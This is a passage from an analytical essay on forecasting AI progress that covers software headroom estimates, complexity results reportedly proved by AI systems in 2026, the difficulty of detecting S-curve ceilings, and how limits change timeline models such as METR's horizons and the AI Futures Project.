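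The additional 4 to 10 OOMs come from Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, which multiplies seven guesses about how AI could learn more efficiently than people:

| Advantage over human learning | Guessed gain |
|---|---|
| Much more training for each connection in the network | 10 to 100,000 times |
| No time spent on irrelevant material | 3 to 10 times |
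| Better material | 3 to 300 times |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
| Combining the traits that make some people abler than others | 3 to 10 times |
| A fundamentally better learning algorithm | 3 to 30 times |
| Better communication between copies | 3 to 10 times |

Together these total 4 to 14 OOMs. Forethought reduced the upper figure to 10 because 14 seemed extremely high and some of the gains might overlap.

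The guess about extra training has the widest range. It relies on a 2022 finding by DeepMind researchers that language models train most efficiently on about 20 pieces of data per parameter. The brain has about 10¹⁴ connections, but if it takes in one piece of data a second, it receives only about 10⁹ in 30 years. By the same rule, a smaller network that trained for longer could match the brain with 10,000 to 100,000 times less computing. But nobody knows whether the rule applies to brains, and counting one second of experience as one piece of data is arbitrary, since a second of sight contains a lot more information than a word.

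The other guesses also have reasons but no measurements. For example, a connection in the brain changes according to what happens near it, whereas gradient descent can adjust a whole network at once. Forethought cites the giraffe's looping nerve to support the idea of a better learning algorithm. The nerve shows that evolution can miss a better design, but not that it missed one in the brain, or by how much.

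By a headroom of 12 OOMs, Forethought means that better software could make an AI as capable as a trillion times more computing would make it with the old software. This doesn't imply that developers could train the same AI with a trillionth of the computing. A trillionth of 10²⁹ FLOP is 10¹⁷, which a brain does in less than two minutes, far too little time to learn a profession. Forethought thinks the possible reduction in computing at a fixed level of ability could be much smaller than 12 OOMs. Forecasters should therefore not use the 12 OOMs to estimate how little computing human-level AI could need. To estimate how capable AI could become, they have to guess what a trillion times more computing would achieve.

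Forethought gives another reason for doubt, which is that its estimate for software is several times larger than any observed improvement. The largest past gain it cites is a drop of about 2 OOMs over three years in the computing needed to train a model as good as GPT-2.

### Proved and assumed limits on algorithms

Mathematics can set limits on software through lower bounds, which are proofs that every possible algorithm for a task needs at least a certain number of steps. Such proofs are difficult because they must cover algorithms nobody has thought of. Computer scientists therefore often assume that one well-studied problem is hard, then show that other problems must be hard if it is. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow listed several such assumptions in *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016). He admitted that nobody could be completely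 confident in them, but thought researchers were unlikely to disprove them soon.

Ten years later, AI proved one of his examples, the unique games conjecture, and disproved another, the strong exponential time hypothesis, along with the weaker hypothesis that it implies. The unique games conjecture implies that even approximate answers to some problems are hard to find. *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) lists the proof among the results that OpenAI released on 6 October.

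That weaker version, the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), concerns a logic problem called 3-SAT. A formula has n variables, each either true or false, and a list of conditions. Each condition gives a value for each of three variables, and is met if at least one of the three has its given value. The problem is to find out whether any choice of values meets all the conditions. Trying every choice takes up to 2ⁿ attempts, or about 10³⁰ for 100 variables. In August 2026, according to *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*, the fastest known algorithm took about 1.307ⁿ steps, or roughly 4 × 10¹¹ for 100 variables. Each extra variable still multiplied the work by about 1.307. ETH holds that for every algorithm, each extra variable multiplies the work by some fixed number above 1, at least on the hardest formulas.

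On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced an algorithm that has none. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives its running time, apart from smaller factors, as 2 to the power of

constant × n × log log n / √(log n)

This exponent grows slightly more slowly than n, so the multiplier for each extra variable gradually falls towards 1. An Anthropic model had found a similar algorithm ten days earlier. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that the model wrote 14 million tokens, or pieces of words, with no human input. Both companies produced proofs that a computer can check.

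Many other supposed limits depended on ETH or its stronger version. One example is edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into another. If the strong version had been true, no algorithm could have computed it in much less than n² steps for texts of length n. The limit may still exist, but researchers have lost their main reason to believe in it. The new algorithm doesn't help with every hard problem. Fortnow explains that translating the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through n cities, into 3-SAT adds too many variables. The best exact algorithm for the travelling salesman problem still takes about 2ⁿ steps.

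The new 3-SAT algorithm has no practical use. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that it tries every possibility unless the formula has at least 2 to the power of 131,071 variables and conditions. The observable universe contains about 2 to the power of 266 atoms. Fortnow (2026), in *Another Step Towards Optiland*, predicts that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the software people already use for such problems. That software can handle many industrial formulas with millions of variables, because real formulas often have a structure that makes them easier than the worst case. People were already solving these large problems while they believed ETH, and refuting it has not helped them solve larger ones.

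### Multiplication and the Fourier transform

The assumed limit on multiplying whole numbers also fell in October. The method taught in schools takes about n² steps for two n-digit numbers. In 2019 the mathematicians David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven found a method that takes about n log n. CNRS's *A faster method for multiplying very big numbers* pointed out at the time that nobody had proved a faster method impossible, but most experts believed that none existed, according to *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm* (Harvey, 2026).

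OpenAI's algorithm takes about n × (log n)^(1 − ε) steps, where ε was 2⁻¹⁸² in the first version. For numbers with as many digits as the observable universe has atoms, the ratio between the old formula and the new one differs from 1 only in the 55th decimal place. Harvey nevertheless calls the improvement enormous, because it grows far faster with n than all the gains since 1971 combined.

As Buterin explains in *What AI math is like* (2026), fast multiplication converts each number's digits with a Fourier transform, multiplies the results point by point, and converts back. The new algorithm saves a little work by doing many parts of the transform at the same time, in batches so large that some of the work can be shared. Buterin describes most of the year's new algorithms as "galactic", meaning faster only on inputs too large to occur in practice. Human mathematicians produce such algorithms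 too. *Integer Multiplication in NlogN Time* (2019) notes that the estimates for Harvey and van der Hoeven's method begin at numbers with 2 to the power of 1,729¹² bits. But the 1971 method that theirs improved on is in everyday use, so theoretical advances can become practical.

A proved limit has replaced the assumed one for the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. The standard algorithm, published in 1965, takes about N log N steps for N samples. An OpenAI result in early October was faster only in what Cook (2026), in *Faster Fourier Transform*, calls a "VERY theoretical sense". On 24 November, OpenAI proved that about N√(log N) steps are enough and that no method of the same general kind can do better. Ignoring constant factors, a signal of a million samples would take roughly 4.5 steps per sample instead of 20. Maier (2026), in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI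 Claims*, therefore puts the greatest possible reduction in steps at a factor of four to five.

The proof covers linear circuits, in which each step adds two earlier values after multiplying each by a fixed number. A 1973 proof had shown that N log N steps were necessary, but only if none of those fixed numbers was larger than 1. The new method avoids that limit by using larger numbers, much as physicists avoided the limit on electron lenses by breaking an assumption of the theorem behind it. The new limit also depends on assumptions. It counts only arithmetic and leaves out the time spent moving data and reading memory, which is most of the time in real programs.

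### What the bounds mean for AI

The most relevant new limit for AI is on matrix multiplication, which combines two square grids of numbers and takes up most of a neural network's computing. The ordinary method needs n³ multiplications for grids with n rows. In 1969 Volker Strassen reduced the exponent from 3 to about 2.81, and by 2024 others had reduced it to about 2.371. Many researchers expected the lowest possible exponent to be 2. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls colleagues who were extremely confident of it. In October OpenAI reached 2.25, and in November it proved that no algorithm can go lower, so the limit is tighter than most experts had assumed.

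This limit also applies to grids of practical size. According to *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier 2026), any exact method needs at least half of n to the power of 2.25 multiplications or divisions. For grids with 10,000 rows, that is 5 × 10⁸, compared with 10¹² for the ordinary method. Better methods could therefore save at most a factor of 2,000, or 3.3 OOMs, and probably much less, since Maier expects no change in practical computing. If software really has 10 or 12 OOMs of headroom, most of it must come from elsewhere. The proof doesn't rule out many other ways to reduce computation, such as using smaller networks, training them on fewer examples or accepting approximate answers.

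A few dramatic results are also weak evidence of how often assumed limits are wrong. Fortnow reports that OpenAI's AI solved fewer than 10 percent of the problems it received, and that none of the October results brought anyone closer to settling P versus NP, the central open question about which problems computers can solve quickly. An assumed limit that is true but very hard to prove would have remained among the unsolved problems.

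Most of these limits also concern algorithms that must give an exact answer for every possible input, which people seldom need from AI. Even for the travelling salesman problem, researchers found a route through 85,900 points in 2006 and proved it was the shortest, although taking 2 to the power of 85,900 steps would have been infeasible. Cryptography is a partial exception, because its security depends on certain problems staying hard, so a faster algorithm could do real damage. Nobody has proved a useful lower bound on the computing required for tasks like translating a book or writing software, partly because nobody can define precisely what counts as a correct answer.

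## Whether a limit shows in the data before it is reached

Nobody has proved where the ceiling on AI lies, so a forecaster might hope to find it in the data, by watching for a trend that starts to bend. Growth that nears a ceiling often follows an S-curve. The standard formula for one is the logistic,

y = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

where y is performance at time t, L is the ceiling, k is the early growth rate, and t₀ is the time at which performance reaches half the ceiling. Long before t₀, the power of e in this formula is far larger than 1, so y is almost the same as

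E = L × e^(k(t − t₀))

which is ordinary exponential growth. Dividing y by E gives

y / E = 1 − y / L

The curve falls short of the exponential by a fraction y/L, the share of the ceiling that the technology has already reached, and its growth rate falls by the same fraction.

| Share of the ceiling reached | Shortfall from the exponential | Time left until half the ceiling, in early doubling times |
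|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 6.6 |
| 5% | 5% | 4.2 |
| 10% | 10% | 3.2 |
| 25% | 25% | 1.6 |

If measurements scatter by about 25 percent, noise hides the shortfall from exponential growth until the technology reaches a quarter of its ceiling, two doublings below it. If measurements are uncertain by a factor of two, the shortfall stays hidden until the technology reaches half its ceiling, one doubling below it. Forecasters also have to estimate the exponential from the same data, which makes the shortfall look smaller than it is.

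Estimating the height of the ceiling is harder still. Suppose the exponential predicts a score of 100 and the true score is 95. The shortfall is 5 percent, so the ceiling is 95 / 0.05, or 1,900. If measurement error raises the score to 98, the estimated ceiling rises to 4,900, and if it lowers the score to 92, the estimate falls to 1,150. A measured score of 100 or more would imply no ceiling. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives this as a reason not to fit a logistic to early data, since tiny differences can produce "wildly different asymptotes".

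Not every limit produces a logistic curve. On a Gompertz curve, another common S-curve, the growth rate falls from the start and drops by 70 percent between 1 and 25 percent of the ceiling, which would be hard to miss. At the other extreme, a technology can grow at full speed until it reaches a limit, much as processor clock speeds rose until chips became too hot.

Long trends may also consist of many S-curves. *The real cost of sequencing* describes the steady progress of computer hardware this way, with each new technique taking over as the last one levels off. An engineer who works on one technique can therefore see a real ceiling coming that doesn't show in the trend for the whole industry.

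### How well simple extrapolation has done

If limits are so hard to see, a forecaster could ignore them and extend the trend. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested this on the costs of 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013). They fitted six rules, none of which included a limit, to the data up to a chosen past year and compared each rule's forecasts with what happened next. One rule was a general form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a steady percentage each year, and another was Wright's law, in which cost depends on total production so far. A third used only annual production, and the others combined these ideas or added a delay.

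Wright's law made the most accurate forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. A rule that combined the two fitted past data well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison.

The two leading rules gave similar results because production usually grew exponentially too. If cost falls by 10 percent a year while total production grows by 30 percent (both as continuous rates), then cost falls by about 21 percent with each doubling of production, and both rules fit the same data. Their forecasts would differ if production levelled off, but the database had no good examples of that, so the test shows little about how either rule performs when demand for a technology runs out. Using both rules also gives little protection against error, because when one predicts too much progress, the other usually does too, by a similar amount, according to *How well do experience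 curves predict technological progress?* (2017).

Errors grew with time, but slowly enough for the forecasts to be useful. From data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues forecast that electricity from home solar systems would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error of a factor of two, and 2 cents in 2030, with an expected error of about a factor of five. They put the cost for large solar plants at two-thirds of the home cost, which implies 4 cents in 2020. The International Renewable Energy Agency later reported a world average of 5.7 cents for large plants that year. The forecast was too optimistic, but well within its stated error.

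Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how quickly such errors should grow. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk, which follows a trend but never makes up for past shocks. If a forecaster has m years of past changes and looks τ years ahead, the expected squared error is

K² × (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

where K is the typical size of a yearly shock. The τ in the last bracket comes from shocks that pile up, and τ²/m comes from misjudging the trend. Transistor prices, for example, fell by an average of 39 percent a year, with yearly shocks of about 24 percent. With 20 years of data, a ten-year forecast should typically be wrong by a factor of 2.7. In practice, bad years tended to follow bad years, which roughly doubled the squared errors and makes the factor about four. But over those ten years the price falls about 150-fold, so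 the forecast is still informative.

Farmer and Lafond checked the formula on 53 technologies, with more than 6,000 forecasts of up to 20 years. The errors grew as predicted. Up to 11 years ahead, they found no clear bias towards optimism or pessimism. Beyond that, progress was slightly slower than forecast, as it would be if the technologies were approaching limits, but few of the data series were long enough to test this.

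They also found that technologies that improve faster have larger shocks. US milk got 2 percent cheaper a year, with shocks of only 2 percent. A limit is therefore hardest to detect in fast-improving technologies, which also reach it soonest. With shocks as large as those in transistor prices, a single bad year looks much like the slowdown from a limit two doublings away.

For solar modules, their method gives a middle forecast for 2024 of 27 cents per watt in 2013 dollars, with a 95 percent range from about 6 cents to $1.25. Chinese manufacturers were selling modules that year for about 10 cents per watt, or 7 cents in 2013 dollars. That price is near the bottom of the range, so if anything the decline in prices had sped up.

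### Ceilings that people named in advance

Experts have often used their knowledge of a technology to predict the end of its trend. The best-known of these predictions concern Moore's law. In 1999 Paul Packan, an engineer at Intel, warned in *Science* that chipmakers would soon face physical barriers that nobody knew how to overcome. For example, the insulating layer inside a transistor was becoming so thin that current would leak through it. In 2007 Intel switched to a hafnium-based insulator, which still worked in a thicker layer.

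In late 1999 Intel's desktop processors had about 28 million transistors, and in 2022 Nvidia's H100 had 80 billion. The number of transistors per chip therefore doubled every two years, as Moore's law predicts. But the H100 is nearly eight times as large as the Intel chips. The number of transistors per square millimetre doubled only about every 2.7 years, so those who expected a slowdown were partly right.

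The strain also showed in the money and labor that progress required. *The real cost of sequencing* cites Rock's law, by which the price of a chip factory doubles about every four years. In 2020 the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Transistor counts alone would not have shown these increases. Rising requirements can therefore give earlier warning than the trend itself, although here the warning came decades before any halt.

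Official solar forecasts were much further off. In 2009 the world had 23 gigawatts of solar capacity, and the International Energy Agency's main scenario had it reaching 244 gigawatts by 2030. Actual capacity passed that level in 2016 and reached about 1,400 gigawatts by the end of 2023. The scenario assumed that governments would adopt no new policies, which accounts for part of the error, but a simple extrapolation would still have been closer. Nagy and colleagues put the doubling time of solar production at roughly three years. At that rate, 23 gigawatts would have grown to about 580 by the end of 2023.

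In 2009 Mark Kryder, a former chief technology officer of the drive maker Seagate, and a colleague projected that if progress continued at its recent pace, a small hard drive in 2020 would hold at least 14 terabytes and cost about $40. The largest drives of that size in 2020 held 5 terabytes and cost more than twice as much. Shrinking the magnetic grains that store each bit had made them unstable, and the planned remedy was to heat the disk with a laser while writing to it. Engineers knew about both the limit and the remedy in 2009, but the remedy took many years longer than manufacturers expected.

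Claims that AI has reached a ceiling have had a mixed record too. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published an essay called *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in March 2022, a year before OpenAI released GPT-4. He argued that neural networks were unreliable and needed to be combined with other methods. His criticism of their reliability has held up better than the claim in his title, since models still present errors as fact.

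In November 2024 several news outlets reported that larger models were bringing smaller gains. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, had plateaued. Pre-training gains did become harder to get, but developers had by then started on another S-curve by training models to reason at length before answering. This brought large improvements in mathematics and programming.

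GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, disappointed many people who had hoped for a leap. Two weeks later, ryan_greenblatt (2025) wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that there had been reasonable arguments for expecting AI to manage eight-hour software tasks by then, and that it was well short of that. Yet he estimated that progress had sped up, with the length of task that AI could complete doubling every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 historically.

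### Whether the AI trend is bending

METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. This measure is useful here because it has no built-in maximum, whereas a test score must flatten as it nears 100 percent even if models keep improving. GPT-4's horizon was about four minutes in March 2023. By May 2026 the best models had reached around 16 hours, beyond which METR considers its measurements unreliable. The longest horizon had therefore doubled nearly eight times in just over three years.

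The growth has sped up. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives METR's doubling time as 196 days for 2019 to 2025 but 131 days since 2023. Several overlapping S-curves can produce this speedup, but a single logistic curve can't, because its proportional growth rate only falls.

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted a logistic curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models and estimated that the midpoint had already passed, on 6 June 2025. A logistic curve is at half its ceiling at the midpoint, and GPT-5's horizon two months later was 2 hours and 17 minutes, so the fit implied a ceiling below about five hours. The paper is dated 9 February 2026, and on 20 February METR added Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon was about 12 hours.

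The method explains much of the error. Ge and colleagues measured the fit in units of time rather than doublings, so missing a long horizon by 10 percent counted far more than missing a short one by half, and the last few models largely determined the curve. Ge and colleagues accepted that exponential growth might continue and did not present their curve as a firm forecast. They aimed to show how fragile such forecasts are, and the quick failure of their own curve supports that.

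They also proposed a second model, in which an AI system's basic abilities and its reasoning each follow a logistic curve, and the two curves are multiplied together. They proved that a product of several logistic curves keeps growing until the last one levels off. In their fit, basic abilities passed their midpoint in November 2024 and reasoning would pass its midpoint in June 2026, after which progress would need a new breakthrough. This is a more plausible account of how a slowdown could happen, but METR's next results showed no slowdown.

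Those results came on 20 November 2026, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models are weaker at tasks that require judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A limit could therefore appear as a gap in performance between kinds of task while the main trend continues unchanged. The tasks are too new to show whether this gap is closing.

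Some critics think the horizon may grow faster than exponentially. In newer models, the chance of success falls less steeply as tasks get longer. If that continued, success would eventually not depend on length at all, and the horizon would be infinite. One participant in *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* finds this plausible but concedes that the trend is noisy, and prefers to extrapolate the horizon directly.

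The way time horizons are measured adds uncertainty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 of METR's tasks and found that those that take people 2 minutes are hardly easier for AI than those that take 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore a much smaller step for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They don't dispute the exponential growth so far. But they point out that among longer tasks, difficulty could again rise little with length, which would make horizons shoot up, or rise steeply, which would make them seem to stall, even if AI's rate of progress hadn't changed.

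It is easier to check how much the trend depends on METR's choices. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for errors in the human times and for people who failed a task. No variation moved the doubling time by more than 10 percent. The horizons themselves were much less certain, and a consistent error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. Changing the tasks affects the doubling time more. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89.

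Suppose that a 25 percent slowdown would be noticeable and that nobody has seen one. If growth is logistic, the ceiling must be at least two doublings away. At the recent pace of about four months per doubling, that guarantees only eight more months of growth. The straight line in METR's data is good evidence against a ceiling just above present systems, but the data would look the same today if the ceiling were a year and a half away. Ruling that out requires other evidence, such as how much further chips can physically improve.

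Evidence on AI's role in speeding up AI research has the same weakness. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR estimates the pace at Anthropic has doubled, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and has found no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns so far. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) warns that much of the evidence has several plausible readings. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) argues that a twofold speedup from extra research labour rules out the strongest claims that a shortage of computing will hold research back, but not that it will do so a little later. Amdahl's formula supports this, because a process that runs twice as fast cannot have spent more than half its time on steps that AI can't speed up, but the maximum speedup could be anywhere above two.

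### A slowdown in chips

Growth in computing power, one of AI's main inputs, has slowed. Epoch AI estimated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023.

Someone who assumed a logistic curve in 2024 would have concluded, because the growth rate had halved, that sales were at about half their ceiling and could at most double. In the two years since, sales have grown about sixfold. The more likely explanation is that 2023 was an unusual year, when companies rushed to buy chips after the success of ChatGPT, and that sales then settled into slower but steady growth. A single drop in the growth rate is weak evidence of a ceiling, and a rate that kept falling year after year would be much stronger evidence.

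The slowdown could still affect forecasts. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that better algorithms account for 46 percent of the growth in time horizons and more computing for the rest. If growth in the computing that goes into AI models halved and nothing else changed, the doubling time would lengthen from 131 days to about 180. The doubling time has not lengthened so far, perhaps because algorithms have improved faster, or because developers have devoted a larger share of their chips to the most useful kinds of training. They can't keep increasing that share indefinitely.

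### Counting the failed warnings

Experts who wrongly declare a technology finished are more likely to be remembered than those who are right, because the technology ends up in use everywhere and the mistake becomes a famous quotation. Correct pessimism usually leaves nothing to remember. Hardly anyone can name the engineers who doubted the nuclear-powered aeroplane, for example, which the US government cancelled in 1961 after spending about a billion dollars. The long list of mistaken experts that people often cite when they expect AI to keep improving is therefore not a random sample.

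Repeated warnings distort the count further. Suppose someone warns every year for 30 years that a trend is about to end, and the trend ends in the thirtieth year. Twenty-nine of the 30 warnings were wrong, even though the limit existed all along. The number of failed warnings about Moore's law depends on how often people issued them, so it is a poor guide to whether the next one will fail.

Optimists have also made large mistakes. Farmer and Lafond note that for several decades, expert forecasts of the cost of US nuclear power were too low by about a factor of three. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. In a 1973 report for the British government's research council, the mathematician James Lighthill argued that AI's methods would fail on realistic problems because the number of possibilities to search grew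 too quickly. He was largely right about the methods of the time, and getting much further took decades and a different approach.

Systematic studies reduce this bias but don't remove it. Nagy and colleagues used every technology for which they could find at least ten years of continuous data, but people rarely collect such data on products that fail early. Farmer and Lafond left out 13 of their 66 technologies, including nuclear power and crude oil, because their costs had not clearly fallen. They judged this from the whole record, which a forecaster at the time could not have seen. Their results therefore show how well extrapolation works for technologies that turn out to keep improving.

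A fairer test is to score forecasts that people wrote down beforehand. The writer Benjamin Todd did this for 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Members of the public and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) were furthest off, and nearly always guessed too low. AI experts did better but were still too cautious, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in yearly revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies reached $100 billion in July. Todd had been more optimistic than most, but even he predicted a score of only 32 percent on the mathematics test FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and models reached 94 percent by September.

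Cotra's forecast was also too slow, and these errors are good evidence that forecasters have recently overestimated obstacles or underestimated new methods. But all the forecasts that Todd scored cover the same year and a half, so there are far fewer independent tests than forecasts. If progress was unusually fast in that period, nearly all the cautious forecasters would have been wrong at once, and they would have looked right if it had suddenly stalled.

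## What a limit does to a numerical forecast

AI's progress so far would look much the same with a ceiling a few doublings away as with none, so a forecaster who wants to include a ceiling has to choose its height on other grounds. Simple division then shows when it would matter. With headroom of H orders of magnitude (OOMs) and growth of g OOMs a year, progress reaches the ceiling after

H / g years

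Forethought put the headroom in software at about 12 OOMs. Growth of half an OOM a year would use that up in 24 years. If AI systems took over AI research and made progress ten times as fast, they would use it up in 2.4 years. A ceiling only 2 OOMs away, which is roughly what Forethought expects of chips designed as they are now, would come much sooner:

| Headroom | Growth of 0.5 OOMs a year | Growth of 5 OOMs a year |
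|---|---|---|
| 2 OOMs | 4 years | 5 months |
| 12 OOMs | 24 years | 2.4 years |

Effective compute has recently grown by about 1 OOM a year, which halves the times in the middle column.

Faster progress would reach the ceiling sooner without raising it. A forecaster who expects steady growth can ignore a ceiling 12 orders of magnitude away until at least the late 2030s. One who expects AI to speed up its own development needs an estimate of the ceiling much earlier, because the ceiling could determine AI's capabilities within a few years of the speedup.

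### An uncertain ceiling

Nobody knows the headroom, so it is more realistic to give it a range. Suppose it is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 24 OOMs, which still averages 12, and that growth is equally likely to be 0.25, 0.5 or 1 OOM a year. The chances of reaching three levels of effective compute are then:

| Increase needed | 5 years, no ceiling | 5 years, uncertain ceiling | 30 years, no ceiling | 30 years, uncertain ceiling |
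|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 OOMs | 67% | 61% | 100% | 92% |
| 5 OOMs | 33% | 26% | 100% | 79% |
| 10 OOMs | 0% | 0% | 67% | 39% |

The ceiling lowers the chance of reaching a given level by the same proportion whatever the deadline. An increase of 5 OOMs becomes about a fifth less likely both within five years and within 30. The ceiling affects longer forecasts more only because they usually concern higher levels, which it is more likely to rule out.

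A forecaster who used the average of 12 OOMs as a fixed value would have missed these effects, because a ceiling at exactly 12 changes nothing in the table. The average headroom also matters. If the headroom is between 0 and 4 OOMs, the chance of gaining 2 OOMs falls to 33 percent within five years and 50 percent within 30, and the larger increases become impossible. If growth is ten times as fast and the headroom is again between 0 and 24 OOMs, the chances of the three increases within five years are 92, 79 and 58 percent, because only the ceiling can then prevent them.

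Some forecasters don't estimate a ceiling. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) mentions a rule of thumb that a trend will probably continue for about as long as it already has. METR's data on the length of tasks AI can complete start in 2019, so by this rule the trend would probably continue for about seven years after the end of 2025. The forecasters wouldn't confidently extend it for thirty years.

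### Caps in published models

Cotra's 2020 forecast, which used the brain to estimate how much computing transformative AI needs, capped three trends. According to Epoch AI, Cotra assumed that the price of computing would fall by at most six orders of magnitude, and that nobody would spend more than 1 percent of the largest country's GDP on a training run. The cap on algorithmic improvement depended on which biological anchor was used.

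The assumed hardware cap had no effect on the median date. If the price of computing halves every 2.5 years, it falls by 0.12 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year and takes 50 years to fall by 6 OOMs. Cotra's model would have reached that cap in about 2070, but its median date was 2052. The spending cap, a guess about budgets, affected the forecast more because it came sooner. If spending on the largest training run was $1 billion in 2025 and doubled every two years, it would reach 1 percent of American GDP in the early 2040s. Growth in effective compute would then fall from about 0.4 OOMs a year to about 0.25.

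Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, another forecast based on computing power, has a parameter that limits how far algorithms can improve on those of 2023. As algorithms near this limit, growth in their efficiency approaches zero. The default range for the limit summarizes opinions from an internal poll.

Tom Davidson extended Cotra's approach by modelling how AI would speed up research and the economy before it could do everything. Open Philanthropy describes the model as one in which developers improve today's approaches rather than find a new paradigm. Any ceiling in such a model therefore applies to one technological trajectory.

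Updated growth rates have changed the results of Davidson's model a lot. With its original settings, the model predicted artificial general intelligence in 2040. The AI Futures Project reports that computing and algorithms both improved faster than Davidson expected, and that with newer data the model gives median dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

The distance to the limit matters more in Davidson and Houlden's 2025 model for Forethought, which simulates a "software intelligence explosion", where AI improves its own software faster and faster without needing more chips. Davidson and Houlden assumed that software could improve by another 6 to 16 orders of magnitude once AI had fully automated AI research. They estimated a 60 percent chance that the explosion would compress more than three years of progress at the recent rate into one year, and a 20 percent chance that it would compress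 more than ten.

At about 1 OOM a year, ten years of progress requires 10 OOMs. If every ceiling from 6 to 16 OOMs were equally likely, the ceiling alone would rule out ten years of progress in 40 percent of the simulations. It would never rule out three years of progress, which requires only 3 OOMs. One co-author later agreed in a discussion of the paper that the uncertainty about the limit was much wider than this range, and that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely. A wider range would also include ceilings below 6 OOMs, where even a rapid explosion would soon end.

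### How the AI Futures Project treats ceilings

The AI Futures Project models AI development in three stages. AI first automates coding, then acquires "research taste", or skill at choosing and interpreting experiments, and then improves itself without human help until it levels off at "the limits of intelligence". The project says these limits slow progress somewhat but usually have little effect on how soon AI becomes superintelligent.

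This result depends on where the model puts the limits. The project calls an AI superintelligent if, at virtually all mental tasks, it leads the best people by twice as much as they lead the median professional. The limits in the model are usually far enough above that level to have little effect. A forecaster who expected AI to level off near the ability of a very intelligent person could use the same equations and conclude that superintelligence would never arrive.

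The project has changed its dates for other reasons. In December 2025, its new model put the automation of coding about five years later than one version of its previous model. Roughly two of those years came from expecting less help from AI before then, partly because the old model had not properly allowed for research becoming harder. Slower growth in computing and staff and the need for computing to run experiments each added about a year. The rest came from revised estimates of how quickly AI was learning to do longer tasks.

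The forecasters also adjust the model's results by hand. Eli Lifland, one of them, moved the median date for automated coding from late 2030 to mid-2032 because of concerns about errors in the model and a possible shortage of training data. Lifland's 90th percentile date moved much further, from 2062 to 2085. Uncertain obstacles often have this effect because they cause long delays in a minority of cases and none in the others.

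In the project's next major revision, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Brendan Halstead allowed for steps in AI research that the model might have missed and that AI can't do in parallel. In a random quarter of the simulations, he set a minimum of six months between automated coding and AI that matches top experts at virtually all mental tasks.

The revision also made clear that all the project's forecasts assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. They therefore exclude government action to slow AI down, one of the limits that people who emphasise institutions consider important. A forecast of what will actually happen has to account for the likelihood of such action.

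In November's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) again moved their forecast dates earlier. They estimated from METR's report on Anthropic that AI was already making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4 percent chance of such a large speedup by then. They now expect AI that can replace a company's human AI researchers to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. METR's report is evidence about how fast AI is progressing, but not about where the limits to that progress are.

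### Slowing that starts far below the ceiling

Forethought warns that progress could slow long before it reaches physical limits, for instance because further improvements take more and more research. Many models represent these diminishing returns with an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives it as

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

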